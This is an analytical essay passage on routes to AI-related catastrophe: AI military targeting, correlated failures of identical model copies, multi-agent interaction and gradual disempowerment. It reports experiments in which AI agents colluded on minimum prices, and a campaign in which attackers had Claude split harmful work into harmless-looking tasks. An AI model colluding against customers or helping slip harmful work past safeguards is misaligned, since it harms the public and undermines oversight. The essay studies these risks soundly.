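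A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work at once and prepare some targets in advance, so this is not the time available for each review. But Steven Feldstein, a former American official interviewed in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), says the time operators have to check a target is "exceedingly small". In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

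On the first day of the war, missiles hit a girls' elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that the attack killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation, but press reports agree on much of what went wrong. According to Just Security, officers prepared the target from outdated intelligence that labelled the school as part of a military base, and they did not check it against current images. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but nobody saw the note.

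AI's part in this is disputed. Some reports that O'Connor cites list over-reliance on AI among the causes, while Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Either way, pressure to strike faster leaves less time to check whether a record is out of date.

The attack on the school was terrible but far short of a catastrophe. A similar mistake could have much worse consequences in a war between nuclear powers. For example, an old record might still describe a building as an ordinary command post after the enemy has begun using it to control nuclear missiles. If an officer approved a strike on it, the enemy could conclude that an attempt to destroy its nuclear forces had begun. This could happen without any AI system having its own goals or firing a weapon.

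### Blame and probability

The dispute over Minab is an example of a wider objection. If a person decides to build a weapon or approves the wrong target, the failure is human, and calling it an AI risk may seem to excuse the person responsible.

This may well be right about blame, but who is to blame is a separate question from what makes a catastrophe more likely. A driver who falls asleep is to blame for the crash that follows, and rumble strips at the edge of the road still prevent such crashes. For anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe, the useful quantity is

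AI's contribution = P(catastrophe with AI) − P(catastrophe without AI)

AI systems can increase the risk of catastrophe even when a person deserves all the blame, as when a terrorist succeeds only because of a chatbot's help. They can also reduce the risk despite making serious mistakes, if people would have made worse ones without them. People already make such mistakes without AI, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did when they shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

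"Without AI" has to mean what people would do instead, such as searching the internet or asking a human analyst, so the biology trials needed a group with internet access alone. Wars have no such comparison group, and the closest substitute is evidence from before and after a military adopts AI. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. A before-and-after comparison cannot establish that AI caused the increase, since other things may have changed at the same time.

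The number of decisions matters as well as their quality. Imagine that an air force carries out 2,000 strikes without AI and hits the wrong target in 1 percent of them. With AI, it carries out 13,000 and hits the wrong target in 0.5 percent. The error rate has halved, but the number of wrong targets hit has risen from 20 to 65. Whether AI is responsible for the extra 45 depends on whether commanders would have ordered as many strikes without it.

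Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether it came from a human or a machine. Someone assigning blame for Minab would look at the officers who did not check the intelligence, but preventing another such strike also means asking why the targeting software did not warn them that the record was years old. Lewis says that militaries don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

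## Catastrophe through many AI systems acting together

Groups of AI systems can fail in ways that tests of a single system would miss, even when none of them is fully autonomous or has goals of its own. Many copies may go wrong at once. For example, an officer who doubts an AI system's recommendation can ask a second system to check it, but if both run on the same model, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Systems that each follow their instructions may also together produce a result nobody wanted. And organisations may hand over so much work to AI, one sensible decision at a time, that people can no longer take it back.

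### Copies that make the same mistake

Engineers often use redundancy, which means having several parts do the same job in case one fails. Suppose ten AI systems check a power station's software for faults, and each misses 10 percent of them. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all ten miss a particular fault is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they are identical and respond the same way, they all miss the same faults, so the chance is still one in ten.

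Real copies would fall somewhere in between, because they might have different instructions or read the software in a different order. Let *s* be the share of faults that the model never notices, *u* the chance that a copy misses any other fault, and *n* the number of copies. If copies miss the other faults independently, then

chance that all copies miss a fault = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*ⁿ

With *s* at 1 percent and *u* at about 9 percent, each copy misses 10 percent of faults. Ten copies together miss almost exactly 1 percent, a hundred million times as many as ten independent checkers would miss. Adding copies can't bring this below 1 percent. A single checker of a different kind that caught half of the faults the copies all miss would help more than another thousand copies.

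Petrov had this better kind of redundancy in 1983, because the ground-based radar did not depend on the satellite. A second program analysing the same satellite data might well have confirmed the false alarm. For similar reasons, Anderson recommends that AI systems monitoring agents run on a different model from the agents, ideally one from a different family.

Agents that share a model can behave very similarly. When Anthropic had 30 agents start building a computer game at the same time, 18 of them named their working version of the code "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, the agents all betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off. Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents will have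 different histories and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

When AI systems behave identically, their failures tend to happen at the same time, even if the average number of failures doesn't change. For example, 10,000 electricity and water companies might each have an AI system with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies have one each day, and engineers from elsewhere can help. If the systems are identical and fail under the same conditions, all 10,000 fail together about once every 1,000 days, and none fail on the other days.

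Such a day could lead to mass death if the companies couldn't return to manual control before people ran out of clean water. Shared failure is therefore a plausible route to catastrophe wherever one model runs services that people can't live without. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, prominent sceptics about AI catastrophe, accept part of this. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) grants that an agent controlling almost every consumer device could destroy data on a catastrophic scale. They consider such concentration of power a bigger problem than AI accidents and want to prevent it.

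The failures Anthropic observed were far smaller. In one experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

### Bad results from obedient systems

The queue might have jammed even if the agents had run on different models, because each had a reason to ask more often when the others did. Using a variety of models doesn't protect against problems that come from how the systems interact.

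In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents, each trying to maximise its own profit, sold the same product, which cost each of them 10 to buy. In standard theory, sellers in such a market undercut one another until the price falls almost to cost. But when the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

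An example shows why an agent might do this without being told to cheat customers. Suppose four sellers share 100 customers at a price of 15. Each sells 25 units at a profit of 5 and earns 125 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14.99 gets all 100 customers and earns 499 that round, but the others then cut their prices too, and profits almost vanish. If all four keep to 15, each has earned 500 after four rounds. An agent that looks a few rounds ahead can work this out, and its owner may be delighted with the result. Customers suffer a real but ordinary harm, paying 50% more than they should.

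Automated systems can also interact too fast for people to step in. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within the hour. Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. For example, one program might be set to sell more shares when trading is busy, because a busy market can absorb them. Other programs could buy those shares and resell them within seconds. The reselling would make the market busier, so the first program would sell faster and the price would drop further, even though every program was working as its owner intended. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

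Groups of agents can also make worse decisions than their members would alone. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on other models between 17 and 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

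For this reason, testing agents one at a time can't show that a group of them is safe. Anderson cites a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had Claude break the work into harmless-looking tasks and passed these to other Claude agents to carry out. People intended the harm in this case, but no agent needed to know what its task was for.

Interaction could lead to mass death most directly in a military crisis, where no regulator can halt both sides. If two hostile states used systems that each responded to the other's preparations for war with preparations 10 percent larger, the preparations would be nearly 11 times their original size after 25 responses. Leaders would have more than three weeks to notice and talk if each response took a day of meetings, but less than half a minute if each took a second. Both systems could obey their orders throughout.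 This case is hypothetical, and the price collusion and the flash crash are much milder than a war.

### Losing control gradually

People might also lose control of society over decades, without any crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen even if AI improves only incrementally and no AI system tries to seize power. The argument has six steps.

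1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them on course partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because economies, states and cultures can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an economy, state or culture already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
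5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and political power can bring in more money.
6. If all three drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

The argument depends most on the second and third steps. A government that needs its people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has to keep them fairly healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes from AI companies to a "rentier state", which gets its income from sources such as oil and so has less reason to listen to its citizens.

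The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway has enormous oil revenues and remains a healthy democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. Countries that already have strong democratic institutions might likewise keep them after AI takes over most work. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries, hospitals and army, so the country has never had a government that could do without its citizens' work.

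Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would shift the burden onto the state. People would then rely for their income on a government that no longer needed them.

They distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs. Chin describes a similar path in which people lose their jobs to AI and cannot afford to survive. Absolute disempowerment could cause mass death. Relative disempowerment would also count as a catastrophe if it became permanent, even if people lived comfortably, because they would have lost control of society.

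### Selection among firms and states

Kulveit and colleagues, like Hendrycks, expect competition to push firms and states into giving up close human oversight. In their account, though, selection acts on institutions instead of AI systems. Firms can meet Lewontin's conditions because they differ in how much they delegate, pass their habits on to new branches and imitators, and grow at different rates.

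Differences in growth alone would change the economy slowly. Suppose firms that delegate heavily to AI make up 10 percent of an industry and grow by 5 percent a year, while the rest grow by 2 percent. By the formula for selection, the ratio of the heavy delegators' share to the other firms' share rises by a factor of 1.05 ÷ 1.02 each year, so they would need about 76 years to reach half the industry. Managers who see a rival saving money by delegating to AI will copy the practice much sooner.

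If delegation spreads mainly by imitation, people are still choosing it, and a government can change what they choose. If a liability rule cost heavy delegators more than their three-point advantage, selection would favor those who delegate less. Nobody can impose such a rule on rival states, so the selection argument is stronger for armies and intelligence services than for shops and banks.

### Collapse after many smaller shocks

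Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that keeps running without needing people, while Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes one that breaks down. She uses "decisive" risk to mean the risk of an abrupt event caused by a single AI system, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI. "Accumulative" risk comes from smaller disruptions that many AI systems cause in different sectors. These disruptions make one another worse and weaken society until one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

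Her main example is set in 2040. Disinformation has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs, and criminals can hack household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrust hinders repairs, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but it gives little reason to think societies can't recover from them, since most economies did. Damage accumulates only if it happens faster than people repair it, and her example assumes that it would. The collapse in her example also begins with a cyberattack, so part of the risk is misuse.

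Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related complaint that both theories consider only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out the opposition that change on this scale would provoke. This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and argue that companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it. But they don't show that the companies would usually win. Jedlička also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before such AI exists.

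### Whether institutions would adapt

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, and under human control. In their account, a new ability matters little until companies turn it into products and people rearrange their work around those products. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

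However, slow adoption is a weak objection to a theory about gradual change, because people would have more time to respond but could still eventually lose control. The main disagreement is over whether people will keep control as they delegate to AI systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kulveit and colleagues that having a person approve every action will usually fail, because the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They trust other kinds of control, including audits, monitoring, automatic shutdown, narrow permissions and actions that people can reverse. Kulveit and colleagues could accept all of these for a single system and still worry about the economy as a whole.

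Narayanan and Kapoor reply to fears of a race to the bottom with examples of industries that regulators have made safer. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo is ahead, while Cruise fell behind partly because it lost its licence. They admit that regulation of social media came too late. People can see who is responsible when a car crashes, but researchers still dispute what harm social media has done. A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to trace to a particular company, so it looks more like social media than self-driving cars.

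They also exclude military AI from their analysis. That is reasonable for an essay, but it leaves out the area where states compete most fiercely and mistakes are most likely to kill many people. They consider accumulative risks very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and their argument is much more convincing for insurance and medicine than for war.

Their later writing is more guarded. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they say that slow adoption supports their view of the job market but not their view of misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. They rely on resilience against misuse, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, but concede that governments have invested too little in it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that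 resilience matters for diffuse risks too, and that the social effects of a technology are hard to foresee. If those effects are hard to foresee, nobody can be confident that institutions will adapt in time.

### What people delegated in 2026

The best evidence on how people supervise agents comes from software engineering. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

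Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Involvement fell from 87 percent for the simplest tasks to 67 percent for complex ones, so people were involved less often where mistakes were harder to spot. Claude classified the actions and couldn't tell a careful review from a perfunctory one. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where a mistake is often easy to undo.

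Programmers have not taken decades to adopt coding agents. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, the proportion of projects showing activity by these agents more than doubled within months after late 2025.

Other industries are more cautious. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that all the wholesale firms surveyed, along with 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms, let agents look things up but not act. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that some firms have pulled back. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that let them make some changes to live software without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 percent in July to 56 percent in August. Such a large drop in one month may partly reflect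 a change in who answered, but it hardly suggests that competition is forcing every firm to delegate.

Larger surveys show organizations delegating decisions to AI without adequate means to control it. In EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), 41 percent of 1,754 business and government leaders said that agents could make or approve important decisions, but only 6 percent had the means to monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. In Pogorelec's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own, and 87 percent saw a gap in how they approve and control it. However, 75 percent of the executives in EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed action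 by AI. EY and IBM both sell services in this area, so they have an interest in finding that companies need help.

These figures are consistent with the early stages of gradual disempowerment, but they are equally consistent with the ordinary problems of adopting a new technology. They are evidence against the strong claim that competition leaves organisations no choice, and also against the claim that control keeps pace with delegation. Gradual loss of control would meet the definition of a catastrophe if it continued to the end, but nobody has yet observed more than its early stages.

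The surveys also don't cover whether an organisation could take the work back from AI, which is the most important fact. Kulveit and colleagues fear that firms will stop training people for jobs that AI may soon do, leaving nobody able to take over. A hospital or tax office could test this by switching off its AI agents for a day each year and seeing what its staff can still do.
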